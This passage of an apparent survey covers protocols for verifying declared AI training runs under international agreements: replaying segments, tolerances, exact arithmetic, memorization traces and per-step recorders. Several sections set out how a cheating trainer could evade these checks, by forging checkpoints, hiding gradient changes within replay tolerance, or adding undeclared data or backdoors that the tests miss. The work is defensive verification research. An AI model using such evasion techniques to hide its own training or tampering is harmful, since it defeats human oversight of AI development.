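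The forger could treat the shard as a small neural network and look for a training run that produces it, but with no true transcript for such a network, it would have to start from scratch, like the thief in proof of learning. The forger could instead reuse the true transcript and change only the data. It would then have to invent examples that send the same signals and gradients through the shard at every step, while the model's error still falls as it would in ordinary training. If the forger instead invented the layers around the shard, those layers would need a believable training history and would have to send the shard the right signals throughout.

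The comparison with proof of learning is less reassuring than intended, because forgers have beaten that method. It is reassuring only if the Verifier also enforces the rules on seeds and data order. The condition about layers also matters, because many different runs lead to the same weights when there is only a single linear layer.

The argument also fits some ways of splitting a model better than others. With pipeline parallelism, each chip holds complete layers that form a small network. With tensor parallelism or full sharding, the strips on a chip don't connect to one another, and it is less clear what a forger would have to do to match them. Frozen layers, as in LoRA, are a more definite weakness. If the Prover retrains only half the layers of a permitted model, the chips holding the other layers will still log shards that match that model's honest transcript.

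The Verifier will often have more than one shard. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip that spends a year on a run logs about 36, and a single false transcript would have to match all of them in the right order. Snapshots from a second chip would restrict the forger further.

The Prover could also be required to record the data that passes between parts of a model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for companies that fine-tune models for clients. It divides a network into blocks of neighbouring layers and commits hashes of the data that crosses from one block to the next, so that a checker can re-run one block alone. This record would prevent a Prover from later inventing the data that enters and leaves a shard. However, a large training run would produce far more data to keep than the fine-tuning the system was designed for.

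### Whether a secure protocol exists

Shavit offered no provably secure protocol in 2023, and Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics. The methods published since then don't include a provably secure protocol that would work for a large model against a hostile state.

Liu and Sharma have proved the most for a method that runs at a useful speed. They prove that an honest record always passes, and they put an upper limit on the chance that a record with a given number of invalid steps will pass. The proofs assume that the Verifier has the full starting weights and optimizer state, and that the component signing the record can be trusted. In the fast version, this component is scrambled software on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it, though a state with skilled hackers might well be able to.

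Cryptographic proofs of training offer a stronger guarantee. Under the definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), a cheater has only a negligible chance of producing an accepted proof unless the committed data, randomness and training procedure generated the model. Such a proof would establish faithfulness, but the definition doesn't rule out a second dataset that leads to the same model. A protocol based on these proofs would still need rules for the seed and the data order.

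*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the two. The trainer commits to its data and starting state, both sides can derive the batches from a shared seed, and a proof for each step links the states before and after it. But the proofs cover only a small set of added weights, such as those in LoRA. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues still consider cryptographic proof of a large language model's full training impractical because it takes too much computation. They instead prove how well a finished model performs on texts chosen by an auditor, which establishes nothing about how it was trained.

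Even without a proven protocol, the Verifier can benefit from keeping its methods secret, because the Prover has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will run. Shavit compares this to the IAEA, which doesn't disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity. Baker and colleagues add that the parties could store programs securely and examine them again when better tests exist. A Prover planning a violation that lasts for years would then have to evade tests developed later.

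## Checking a record by re-running parts of it

Proof of learning, and most of the methods proposed since, depend on re-running short segments of the declared training. But computers rarely repeat a long calculation exactly, so the check has to allow some mismatch, and a forger can exploit that allowance.

### One replay from start to finish

Suppose the Prover saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and committed hashes of its checkpoints, batches, code and settings. The Verifier then picks a segment at random, from step 63,000 to step 63,100.

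1. The Prover loads the checkpoint from step 63,000, the next 100 batches, the code and the settings onto the checking machine.
2. The machine hashes every file and compares the results with the commitments, so the Prover can't bring files prepared for the occasion.
3. The machine restores the weights, the optimizer state and the random number generator, and carries out the 100 steps.
4. It compares the weights it ends with, W′, with the weights W in the Prover's checkpoint for step 63,100.

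In the test Shavit describes, the segment passes if ‖W − W′‖₂ < ε. The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated by squaring the difference for each weight, adding up the squares, and taking the square root. The tolerance ε depends on hardware noise and the number of steps.

The machine should compare the optimizer state too. The running averages in that state affect the weight updates for many steps, so a Prover that could invent a new optimizer state for each segment could use it to steer the training.

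### Why honest replays give different numbers

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16, a 16-bit format. If the computer first adds 65,504 and −65,504, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If it first adds −65,504 and 1, the exact result is −65,503, but FP16 values in this range are 32 apart, so the computer rounds to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

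Training consists largely of such sums, and their order can change for several reasons:

- **Software.** A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, may divide a sum among the chip's cores differently from one version or batch size to another.
- **Chip design.** In the tests by Badash and colleagues, the matrix circuits of NVIDIA's Ampere generation (such as the A100) added 16 products in two stages. Those of the newer Hopper generation added them all at once and kept one more bit of precision.
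- **Cluster size.** The chips in a large run also add their gradients together, and a smaller checking cluster has to group these additions differently.

The differences then compound. After one step the replay has slightly different weights, so it calculates slightly different gradients, which move its weights further from those of the original run. Jia and colleagues' replay of ResNet-20 drifted away from the original run in this way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports the same pattern for fine-tuning, where the error grew with the number of steps in a replay and with the number of layers.

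### The choice of tolerance

If the tolerance is too tight, honest Provers fail. In the worst case *OVIG* tested, a tolerance set from the first 100 steps of training wrongly rejected 0.433 percent of the next 3,000 steps. If failures were independent, an honest Prover facing 100 replays at that rate would fail at least one about 35 percent of the time. One failed replay therefore can't count as proof of cheating, and the Verifier would need an agreed second check before accusing anyone.

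If the tolerance is too loose, forgeries pass. OVIG's experiments include an attacker that knows the tolerance and alters the true gradient as much as the test allows, aiming to change one of the model's predictions. The targets were 100 examples on which the model only narrowly preferred the right answer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded when the checker measured the distance between weights and set the tolerance at the largest honest error.

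| Steps in each replay | BERT-large (language) | Qwen3-4B (language) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer replays contain more noise even when nobody has cheated, so they need a wider tolerance, which lets an attacker make larger changes without being detected. Ordinary performance tests wouldn't reveal the damage. In a separate run without a tolerance test, the attack changed all ten predictions it targeted in ResNet-152, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 percent.

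A state that broke a treaty would gain little from flipping a few close decisions. Accumulated changes are a bigger worry. Every replay starts from the Prover's own checkpoint, so a change that passes the check in one segment carries over into the next. Over thousands of segments, the Prover might move the model far from where the declared data would have taken it. OVIG's attacks lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show how far the model could move.

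### Making the arithmetic repeatable

If an honest replay reproduced every bit, the checker could compare hashes, and a forger could not pass off changes as numerical noise. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library called RepOps for this purpose. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many terms. RepOps lets the chip work on different sums at the same time but adds the terms within each sum one by one in a fixed order, so different GPU models give identical results.

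The fixed order leaves part of the chip idle, which slows training considerably. RepOps also works only on a single GPU and only in FP32, a 32-bit format, whereas large runs use thousands of chips and lower-precision numbers. Arun and colleagues think the same principle would work across many GPUs if the library fixed the order in which the GPUs' results are combined, but they left that for later. The problem would be easier if the checking cluster used the same chip model as the Prover, because the two sides would only have to control the software.

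In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to remove the noise by rounding. The trainer does each operation in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the result to 32 bits. The noise normally affects only the extra digits, so rounding removes it. Occasionally a result lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one machine would round it up and another down. The trainer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the checker rounds the same way.

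According to Arun and colleagues, this record takes 18 megabytes per training step for GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which adds up to 1.8 terabytes over 100,000 steps. They also object that the noise isn't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. The method is poorly suited to low-precision training because it relies on more precise arithmetic to get exact results.

Badash and colleagues leave the Prover's training unchanged and have the checker imitate the chip. NVIDIA doesn't fully publish how its matrix circuits round and add, so they worked it out with specially chosen inputs. For example, to learn which terms the chip adds together first, they made some large terms cancel and checked whether very small terms survived. A program based on these findings, running on an ordinary processor, correctly reproduced every bit of the results of 100,000 random multiplications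 of 16 × 16 matrices.

With this program, a Verifier could use another maker's processor to check an NVIDIA chip's work. So far the program covers only matrix multiplication. Badash and colleagues have not yet reproduced attention (the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another), a complete model, or training across many chips. An ordinary processor would also be far too slow to repeat whole segments of a large run.

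### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Exact arithmetic makes it possible to settle disagreements with very little computation. Verde, the protocol for which Arun and colleagues built RepOps, has two trainers do the same job and a referee decide between them:

1. The trainers report the hash of their final model. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, both trainers send the hashes of their saved checkpoints. The referee finds the earliest checkpoint on which they disagree, and the trainers re-run the stretch just before it, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until they have found the exact step where they diverged.
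3. Both trainers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. The referee settles the dispute from the records or, if only the outputs differ, by repeating that operation.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers re-run less than 6 percent of the training. The referee uses about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

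The guarantee holds only if at least one trainer is honest, since the referee will otherwise accept a wrong result. An arms-control agreement has no natural second trainer. If the Verifier acted as the second trainer, it would have to pay to repeat the whole run and see all the data.

The procedure looks more useful after a failed replay, when the Prover's record can be compared with the checking machine's. Finding the first operation where they differ would help distinguish a fault from fraud. A bit flipped by a cosmic ray should appear as one wrong number in an otherwise correct output, while undeclared training data would appear in the inputs. A single matrix multiplication is also small enough to repeat with the program by Badash and colleagues, on hardware that neither side's chipmaker built.

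### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG allows for inexact replays and compares gradients to measure how much a replay differs from the Prover's checkpoint. The distance between the weights is a less useful measure, because equally large shifts in the weights can have very different effects on training, depending on their direction. After finishing the replay, OVIG calculates the gradient at both the replayed weights and the committed ones, using the same batch, and compares the two gradients number by number.

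The check then sorts the differences by size and compares them with a limit at each of 23 points, from the smallest few percent to the largest, because a single total could hide a large change to a small number of weights. The limits come from honest replays on ten NVIDIA and AMD GPU models and are multiplied by three for safety.

With this test, the attack on close decisions failed on all three models, even with 2,000 steps in each replay. OVIG also caught every attempt at four simpler kinds of cheating: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. OVIG rarely raised false alarms. It rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest intervals when a limit set for one kind of training was used for another.

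These are the best results for a test with a tolerance, but they come from small-scale fine-tuning. The main language experiments trained about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights. The study did not cover attacks aimed directly at the optimizer state. The method also depends on someone honest setting the limits. A Prover that supplied the reference runs could add noise to them to widen the tolerance. Similarly, an operator could make the electric-current detector miss later training by also training during its reference measurements.

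### Re-running a block of layers

Replaying the training of a large model normally requires a machine that can hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* avoids this by dividing the training run into blocks, each covering a group of neighbouring layers for only a few training steps. The trainer commits to the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each block, and to the activations and gradients that cross its edges.

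To check a block, the checker loads its starting weights, feeds in the recorded activations from the layers below and the recorded gradients from the layers above, and repeats the steps. Every edge belongs to two blocks, so one block's recorded output is also its neighbour's input. A Prover that falsifies an edge to make one block pass will cause the neighbouring block to fail.

The checks ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that is meant to be impossible for its owner to read or alter. The enclave had 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a complete training step of the larger models. For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, checking four layers over eight steps took 48 seconds. The drawback is that the trainer has to keep a lot of data. At that block size, it was 146 gigabytes for just 2,048 training examples.

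The study also tested whether an attacker could hide a backdoor within the tolerance. The backdoor required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the replay errors. The attacker in this study changed the weights all at once, while OVIG's attacker spread its changes over 100 steps, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict OVIG's results for weight distances. An attacker that spread a backdoor over many blocks might need only a small change in each.

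The measured costs of these methods are hard to compare directly, because the experiments used different models and hardware:

| Method | What the checker compares | Extra cost | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Exact results | 67% more training time on an A100, 374% on an older T4 | Llama with 1 billion weights, one GPU |
| Rounding record | Exact results | 20–40% more training time | GPT-2 |
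| *OVIG* | Gradients, within a tolerance | 14% more computation, including checks of 5% of the run by five checkers | 25 million weights of Qwen3-4B |
| *Trusting What You Cannot See* | Weights, gradients and activations, within a tolerance | 11–36% more training time, before any checks | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B |

### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the answers don't exist before training, neither Shavit's advance commitment nor Choi and colleagues' seed rule fully covers them. Arun and colleagues, OVIG and *Trusting What You Cannot See* all ran their experiments on fixed datasets, so their results don't solve this problem.

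The Prover could instead commit to the data as it appears. For each round of training, the record would have to include:

- the version of the weights that wrote the answers;
- the prompts, and the random numbers that decided each token;
- the answers, along with anything the model received from outside, such as web pages or the output of other programs;
- the scores, and the program or model that gave them;
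- the order in which the answers entered the updates.

If the Prover commits to each round's answers before using them, a checker can replay the update just as in ordinary training. The checker must also confirm that the answers came from the declared weights. Otherwise the Prover could insert text from people or a forbidden model.

The checker can feed the recorded answer into the model and test, at each token, whether the recorded random number would have led to the same choice. Rounding differences should then cause disagreement only where the choice between tokens was very close. Generating the answers again wouldn't work well, because a small rounding difference can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

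*Trusting What You Cannot See* tested a related check on models that answer customers' requests. Recording the evidence slowed responses from two language models by 4 to 15 percent and took roughly 1 to 4 megabytes per request. Checking one block took 6 to 27 seconds. At 1 megabyte per answer, the evidence for a run that generated 100 million answers would need 100 terabytes of storage.

Low precision was a more serious problem. In 16-bit bfloat16, the error from honest computation was often as large as the change an attacker needed to alter the model's output, so no tolerance could separate honest runs from attacks. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A developer that generates its training answers in 16 bits would have to switch to 32 bits, which is slower, or make its arithmetic exactly repeatable.

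Even with a perfect check of authorship, the Prover could generate many answers and record only those that push the model in the direction it wants. Deriving each round's random numbers from the hash committed in the previous round would make this harder, as Choi and colleagues' seed rule does for fixed data. Material from outside is harder still to control, because a web page may have changed by the time of the audit. The checker can confirm what was recorded as the model's input, but may have no way to confirm that the page ever existed.

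### Where the replay takes place

A Prover won't hand its weights and data to a rival, so the replay has to happen somewhere that releases only the result. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that is not connected to any network. The Prover brings its transcript to the cluster, which confirms that the files match the hashes the Verifier holds, runs the replay and reports whether both steps succeeded. The same cluster can then test whether the run followed the rules, for instance by measuring the finished model's score on an agreed test.

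A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but a series of them can reveal much more. A Verifier that could run any test it liked might ask whether the learning rate was above a certain value, then narrow the range with each further test. The Prover will therefore want to approve the tests, or at least what they may report, but the Verifier has an interest in keeping them secret. A compromise would be for the Verifier to show each test only after the Prover has committed to its transcript. The Prover could then still refuse a test that would reveal too much, but could no longer change the transcript to suit the test.

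The cluster's size limits what it can replay. If a run used 10,000 chips and took 10 seconds per step, a cluster of 100 similar chips would need about 17 minutes per step and 28 hours for a 100-step segment. Checking blocks of layers would reduce the time and memory needed.

The neutral cluster also has to stay compatible with the Prover's hardware, which Shavit expects to be difficult. He suggests looking for tests that leave most of the work to the Prover's own data centre. For example, the Verifier could ask for extra checkpoints between two that the Prover has already committed, each with a lower error than the one before. A Prover with a genuine transcript could recompute them, but a forger might not be able to. The cluster would then only have to confirm some properties of the answers, so it wouldn't need to be equipped for large-scale training.

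Finding chips that two rival states both trust may be harder than any of this. Cankaya would avoid needing a trusted processor by repeating each calculation, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the site. Both sides would then have to trust only analog components simple enough to inspect.

| Place of the check | What the Verifier must trust | What the Prover must trust |
|---|---|---|
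| Trusted cluster | The cluster calculates correctly and reports the true result | Nothing but the result gets out |
| Secure enclave in the Prover's data centre | The enclave's maker, and that the Prover hasn't broken into it | The enclave's code reveals only the result |
| Cross-checked machines | The inspectable parts and the physical monitoring | The same, and that only the agreed result gets out |
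| *OVIG*'s committee | Most members are honest, and so is whoever set the limits | The members, who see the data |
| Verde's referee | At least one trainer is honest | The other trainer and the referee, who have the data |

The committee and the referee both expose the Prover's data, so they suit companies that buy training from one another better than they suit rival states. The enclave is also a weak choice for rival states, because a state could attack hardware in its own building. But the tests from these arrangements could also run on a trusted cluster. The cluster could compare gradients as OVIG does, re-run single blocks of layers, and trace a failed replay to one operation, while showing the Verifier only the outcome.

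## Testing whether the declared training data is the real data

A Verifier can realistically replay only a small share of a long training run, so Choi and colleagues developed a test that uses little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. The test measures how well each checkpoint predicts the data that the Prover says the model had just seen, without repeating any training.

### The trace of recent data

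A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss on the text measures how badly it predicts. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text a little more than the loss on similar texts the model has never seen. This difference is largest right after the model trains on the text and shrinks as training continues, so each checkpoint contains evidence of the data it was most recently trained on.

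Measuring the trace requires some held-out examples, which come from the same source but which the model never trains on. For a training example d and a checkpoint W, the measure is:

mem(d, W) = (average loss of W on the held-out examples) − (loss of W on d)

Suppose the Prover says that a document was in the eighth segment, between checkpoints 7 and 8. With invented figures, the measure might change like this:

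| Checkpoint | Average held-out loss | Loss on the document | mem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, just before the document | 3.20 | 3.22 | −0.02 |
| 8, just after it | 3.18 | 3.12 | 0.06 |
| 12, much later | 3.12 | 3.09 | 0.03 |

The loss on the document falls by 0.10 between checkpoints 7 and 8. The loss on held-out examples also falls by 0.02, so that much of the drop is general improvement, and the remaining 0.08 is the rise in mem. Choi and colleagues found this rise more informative than the level of mem, which also depends on how predictable a document is. For example, a recipe may have a low loss even if the model was never trained on it. A single document is weak evidence, so the test combines many.

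### Why the order must be random

A Prover that chose the held-out examples itself could pick unusually difficult ones, which would make the declared training data look well learned by comparison. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) notes that a related method, dataset inference, works only if the held-out data is a random split. It also cites an argument by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that without such randomization no one can prove that a model was trained on a particular text. Choi and colleagues' rule for deriving the data order from a hash of the data solves this problem, because the held-out examples are the last ones in that order.

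The rule also makes a false dataset easier to detect. Any change to the declared data changes the whole order, so the traces of recent data in the real checkpoints won't match the declared order.

To test the declared order, the Verifier first estimates the median rise in mem at a checkpoint for examples from the whole run. It then samples examples from the segment that supposedly came just before the checkpoint and counts how many rose by more than the median. If the declared order is false, each example has an even chance of exceeding the median, and the chance that at least 70 out of 100 would exceed it is about 1 in 25,000. The Verifier can combine the counts from all checkpoints, so it needs only a few examples from each.

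The test can identify which segment an example belongs to, but not its position within that segment. The Prover must therefore save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data, or the test couldn't check the data's order.

### The main experiments

Choi and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The run took 18,000 steps and used about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, the research group that trained the Pythia models, has published the exact order in which the models were trained on their data.

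In the GPT-2 run, average mem for each segment was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that segment. The pattern disappeared when the model trained in a different random order from the one tested, so it depended on the order and not on a general property of the texts. In a run with two passes through reshuffled data, the pattern appeared in both passes.

Most individual examples showed the effect, so small samples were enough. The main tests used 1 percent of the training data, and in some cases even 0.1 percent showed the pattern.

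For each sampled example, the Verifier calculates four losses: the example's loss at the checkpoints before and after the segment, the loss on one held-out example, and the loss on one training example from elsewhere in the run. Each loss takes about a third as much compute as training on an example, so testing a 1 percent sample takes 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3 percent of the compute used for training. Hashing the data and replaying suspicious segments take additional compute.

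Even 1.3 percent of a very large run is a lot of computation. If a trusted cluster had 1 percent as many chips as the original run and the same efficiency, the test would take about 1.3 times as long as the run. Sampling 0.1 percent of the data would shorten the test to about an eighth of the run's length.

The test works only on complete checkpoints, because a single shard can't predict text. Connecting a checkpoint to a logged snapshot still requires a replay.

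### Invented checkpoints

The first kind of false record that Choi and colleagues tested had some neighbouring checkpoints from different training runs. For instance, a Prover could declare the beginning of one run and the end of another to hide the data that the second run used before the join.

The researchers simulated a spliced training record by switching from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between successive checkpoints jumped at the splice, which would lead the Verifier to replay that segment. The memorization test also exposed the switch, because the checkpoints after the splice showed no lasting memorization of the data declared before it. Checking for this older memorization requires testing each segment against more checkpoints, and the 1.3 percent figure doesn't include those extra tests.

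A forger can avoid the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints that change gradually. In the simulation, even their held-out loss looked normal. But the invented checkpoints had not been trained on their declared data, and checking a 1 percent sample of that data was enough to show that they lacked the traces training leaves. The same test worked on the 1-billion-weight Pythia model.

### Omitted data

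A Prover might claim to have trained on more data than it did, for example to get credit for safety training it skipped. Choi and colleagues estimate the missing share from the examples whose mem rose least.

The Verifier finds the cutoff below which the lowest 10 percent of held-out examples fall. Examples that the model really trained on should rarely fall below it, but omitted examples should behave like held-out ones. The estimate is:

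λ = (share of the segment's examples below the cutoff) ÷ (share of held-out examples below the cutoff)

Suppose only 0.2 percent of the examples in an honest segment fall below the cutoff. Then λ is 0.2 ÷ 10, or 2 percent. If the Prover omits half the segment, the half it used contributes 0.1 percent and the omitted half contributes 5 percent, so λ rises to 5.1 ÷ 10, or 51 percent. This is slightly higher than the true omitted share of 50 percent because some examples the model trained on also fall below the cutoff.

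A low λ therefore suggests that little data is missing, but a high λ doesn't prove that any is, so the Verifier should replay the segment when λ is high. In GPT-2 runs that omitted 0, 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data, λ consistently distinguished complete segments from the rest. These tests used 1 percent of the training data and 20 random seeds. The estimate also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but not for the one with 70 million weights.

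For the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, λ was about 5 percent for honest segments when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce storage, but the Verifier could no longer rule out omissions of a few percent.

The calculation also assumes that the omitted examples are a random selection. Even when this assumption held, λ was below the true share in some of the GPT-2 tests, so λ isn't a strict upper limit. A Prover might push λ further below the true share by omitting documents that closely resemble others it used, since the model would probably learn to predict the omitted ones anyway.

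### Undeclared extra data

For most rules in an AI agreement, the more serious deception is training on undeclared data. The memorization test can't detect this, because the Verifier can measure traces only of examples it has. The declared data leaves its usual traces even if the model also trained on something else.

Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more data, in the form of code from the software-sharing site GitHub, to one segment of a GPT-2 run. The memorization test with a 1 percent sample detected neither addition. But the extra training moved the weights further than usual, so the distance between checkpoints spiked visibly, and replaying the segment produced different weights from the declared ones. A replay also detected an addition of about 3 percent to a segment of the smallest Pythia model's training.

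The three kinds of check partly compensate for one another's weaknesses. If the Prover leaves out some declared data to make room for the secret data, the spike shrinks but λ should rise. If it adds a little data to every segment, no segment stands out, but a few random replays should find a mismatch. The full protocol therefore replays some random segments as well as those that look suspicious.

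Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can still miss modest additions to a few segments. If a run has 1,000 segments and the Prover adds data to five without causing a visible spike, replaying 50 segments at random will miss all five about 77 percent of the time. The protocol also can't reliably detect backdoors made through small data additions or small direct changes to the weights. Undeclared changes to the training settings might hide larger ones.

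Liu and Sharma consider this gap a central weakness of statistical tests, since a valid pattern of traces doesn't rule out undeclared data. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, Choi and colleagues' memorization test couldn't reliably detect added sequences. Liu and Sharma's method, which records every training step and re-runs about 1 percent of them, detected with near certainty additions large enough for effective poisoning. The criticism of the memorization test is fair, but Choi and colleagues never intended it to detect additions without the weight distances and replays.

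*OVIG* found a similar weakness with its attack on close decisions. Against a memorization test on segments of ten steps, the attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded on 86 percent of its targets, the same rate as with no check. The attacker still trained on all the declared data and only added a push in another direction, so the traces of memorization remained. OVIG used its own version of the test, without the rest of Choi and colleagues' protocol.

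How much the gap matters depends on the rule. A Prover would need a lot of extra training to break a limit on total compute by a wide margin, and that much training is hard to confine to a few inconspicuous segments. A ban on certain content is harder to enforce because a small share of the data can break it. In the GPT-2 experiment, 5 percent of one segment was about 25 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and Sharma, found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples. As training runs grow, the poisoned share can therefore become too small for any test based on percentages to detect.

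### Evidence from larger models

Choi and colleagues found that traces became clearer as models grew from 70 million to 1 billion weights. The traces weakened towards the end of training, when trainers usually reduce the size of each update. In the last checkpoints of the smallest of the three Pythia models, recently seen examples were hard to tell apart from held-out ones, but the largest model still showed a clear difference.

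The best evidence for larger models comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which aims to help developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. The test checks whether the suspect model predicts the developer's later training examples better than the earlier ones. If the developer shuffled its data and the suspect model is independent, how well that model predicts an example should be unrelated to when the developer trained on it, whatever the data contains.

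They applied the test to models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which had 1 billion to 12 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The correlation between training order and prediction was usually only 0.001 to 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match. With enough examples, even a correlation this weak was clearly detectable. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions, the result would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tries.

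The test also exposed an apparent error in a model's documentation. EleutherAI describes one Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights as trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its predictions matched the training order of the original dataset instead. The probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Detecting this mismatch is close to what a Verifier would have to do, though the model's makers weren't trying to deceive anyone.

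A trace of the data's order can survive much further training. One OLMo model with 7 billion weights still showed the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens. A second one did so after another 2.3 trillion, but detecting it required testing four times as many tokens. A Verifier might therefore learn something about early training even if the Prover has lost some checkpoints. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest testing only data whose order the developer is willing to reveal, such as its Wikipedia articles. This would keep the rest of the data secret, but the Verifier would learn less about it.

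#### Single-pass training

Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, which leaves weaker traces than repetition does, but the effect doesn't depend on repetition. The main GPT-2 experiment used less than one full pass, and Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the order of the training data in models that had just finished their first pass.

Choi and colleagues' test can detect a much weaker effect than membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model trained on a given text. Their test combines many examples and compares checkpoints from just before and just after the model supposedly trained on them, while membership inference has to judge individual texts, usually from the finished model. Their results therefore need not contradict the weak results reported for membership inference. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, describes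 research in which these methods barely did better than guessing on Pythia models, partly because the models had trained on a huge amount of data for about one pass.

*Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, also reported that training order had little influence on memorization. It counted a text as memorized only if a model could continue it word for word. A model can become slightly better at predicting a text long before it can reproduce it, and the later studies measured this smaller change.

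*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations may also provide evidence. After a model was fine-tuned in several stages, a simple linear measurement of its activations could show when it had learned something, even after much further training on shuffled data. It is not yet known whether this also holds for a model's original training.

None of these studies tested a model near the size of today's largest. The trend with size is encouraging, but Choi and colleagues call for tests on other training methods and designs, such as image models, which are often trained many times over on a smaller dataset. They also wonder whether the effect survives differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example. If it doesn't, a Prover could weaken the traces by choosing that method, though the Verifier could require a different one.

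#### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning. Even if the Prover fixed the order of the data by recording each round's answers before using them, the traces might look different. The model wrote the answers, so its loss on them is already low before it trains on them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and may make low-scoring ones less likely, which would raise the loss on them.

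A test for reinforcement learning would probably have to take the scores into account and compare the answers used in training with unused ones from the same version of the model. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the original training order in models even after fine-tuning, including training on people's preferences between answers. This can help confirm which base model a developer started from, but it doesn't show what data the fine-tuning used.

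## Commitments at every training step and cryptographic proofs

If a training step takes ten seconds and snapshots are ten days apart on average, a chip completes about 86,400 steps between snapshots. Checkpoints divide that period into shorter segments, but a Prover can still add undeclared data to segments that no one replays. A commitment at every step would leave less room for this, because the Prover would have to commit to its account of each step before anyone chose which steps to check. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further and show that the Prover did the declared computation correctly, without revealing the model or the data.

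### Recording every step

Training Witnesses adds a recorder, a program that runs beside the training program on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma built it for research, where readers rarely have the computing power to repeat the training behind a paper's claims. Researchers can send the resulting certificates to a public website, which checks them and lists the certified runs.

For each gradient step, the recorder does the following:

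1. Before the step, it writes down fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. After the step, it writes down fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from these entries and a secret. In the experiments, this number selected about 1 percent of steps for checking.
4. If the step is selected, the recorder restores the earlier state, repeats the step and compares the outcome with the entries.
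5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous record, then replaces its signing key with a new one.

Each record contains the hash of the one before, so altering a record breaks the chain from that point on. Each key signs only one record, so someone who steals the current key can't use it to re-sign earlier records.

The Prover learns whether the recorder will replay a step only after committing to the result, so it can't cheat only on the steps that go unchecked. It could still restart the whole run until the recorder happened not to replay any step it had cheated on. To prevent this, Liu and Sharma give each run a single-use number and count an aborted run as a failure. That rule would be hard to apply to a large run, because 10,000 GPUs would have an unexpected hardware failure about every five hours at the rate Cankaya and colleagues estimated from Meta's Llama 3 training.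 An agreement would need a way to resume a run after a crash without giving the Prover a new random selection of steps to be replayed.

Replaying a step immediately on the same hardware reproduces every bit, which avoids many of the tolerance problems of later replays on other machines. The Prover also doesn't have to keep a checkpoint for each replay. The recorder needs a fixed version of the training program, so it takes the compiled code for one step, measures its size and commits to its hash. Without a size limit, a Prover could hide a dataset inside the program and declare a harmless dataset instead.

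The recorder hashes the whole data batch and also makes a short hash of every run of tokens of a set length. A Verifier that has a particular text can then check whether the declared training included it. It can also check that a text was absent, which Choi and colleagues' memorization test can't do. This check would suit a rule that bans certain documents, but it finds only exact copies, so a reworded document would pass. A rival state could use the hashes to test guesses about the Prover's data, so the Prover would probably want to keep the record inside a trusted cluster.

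### Why a hidden change must touch many weights

Fingerprinting all of a large model at every step would take too long. The recorder therefore multiplies each row of every weight matrix by a small set of fixed directions and hashes only the results, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch.

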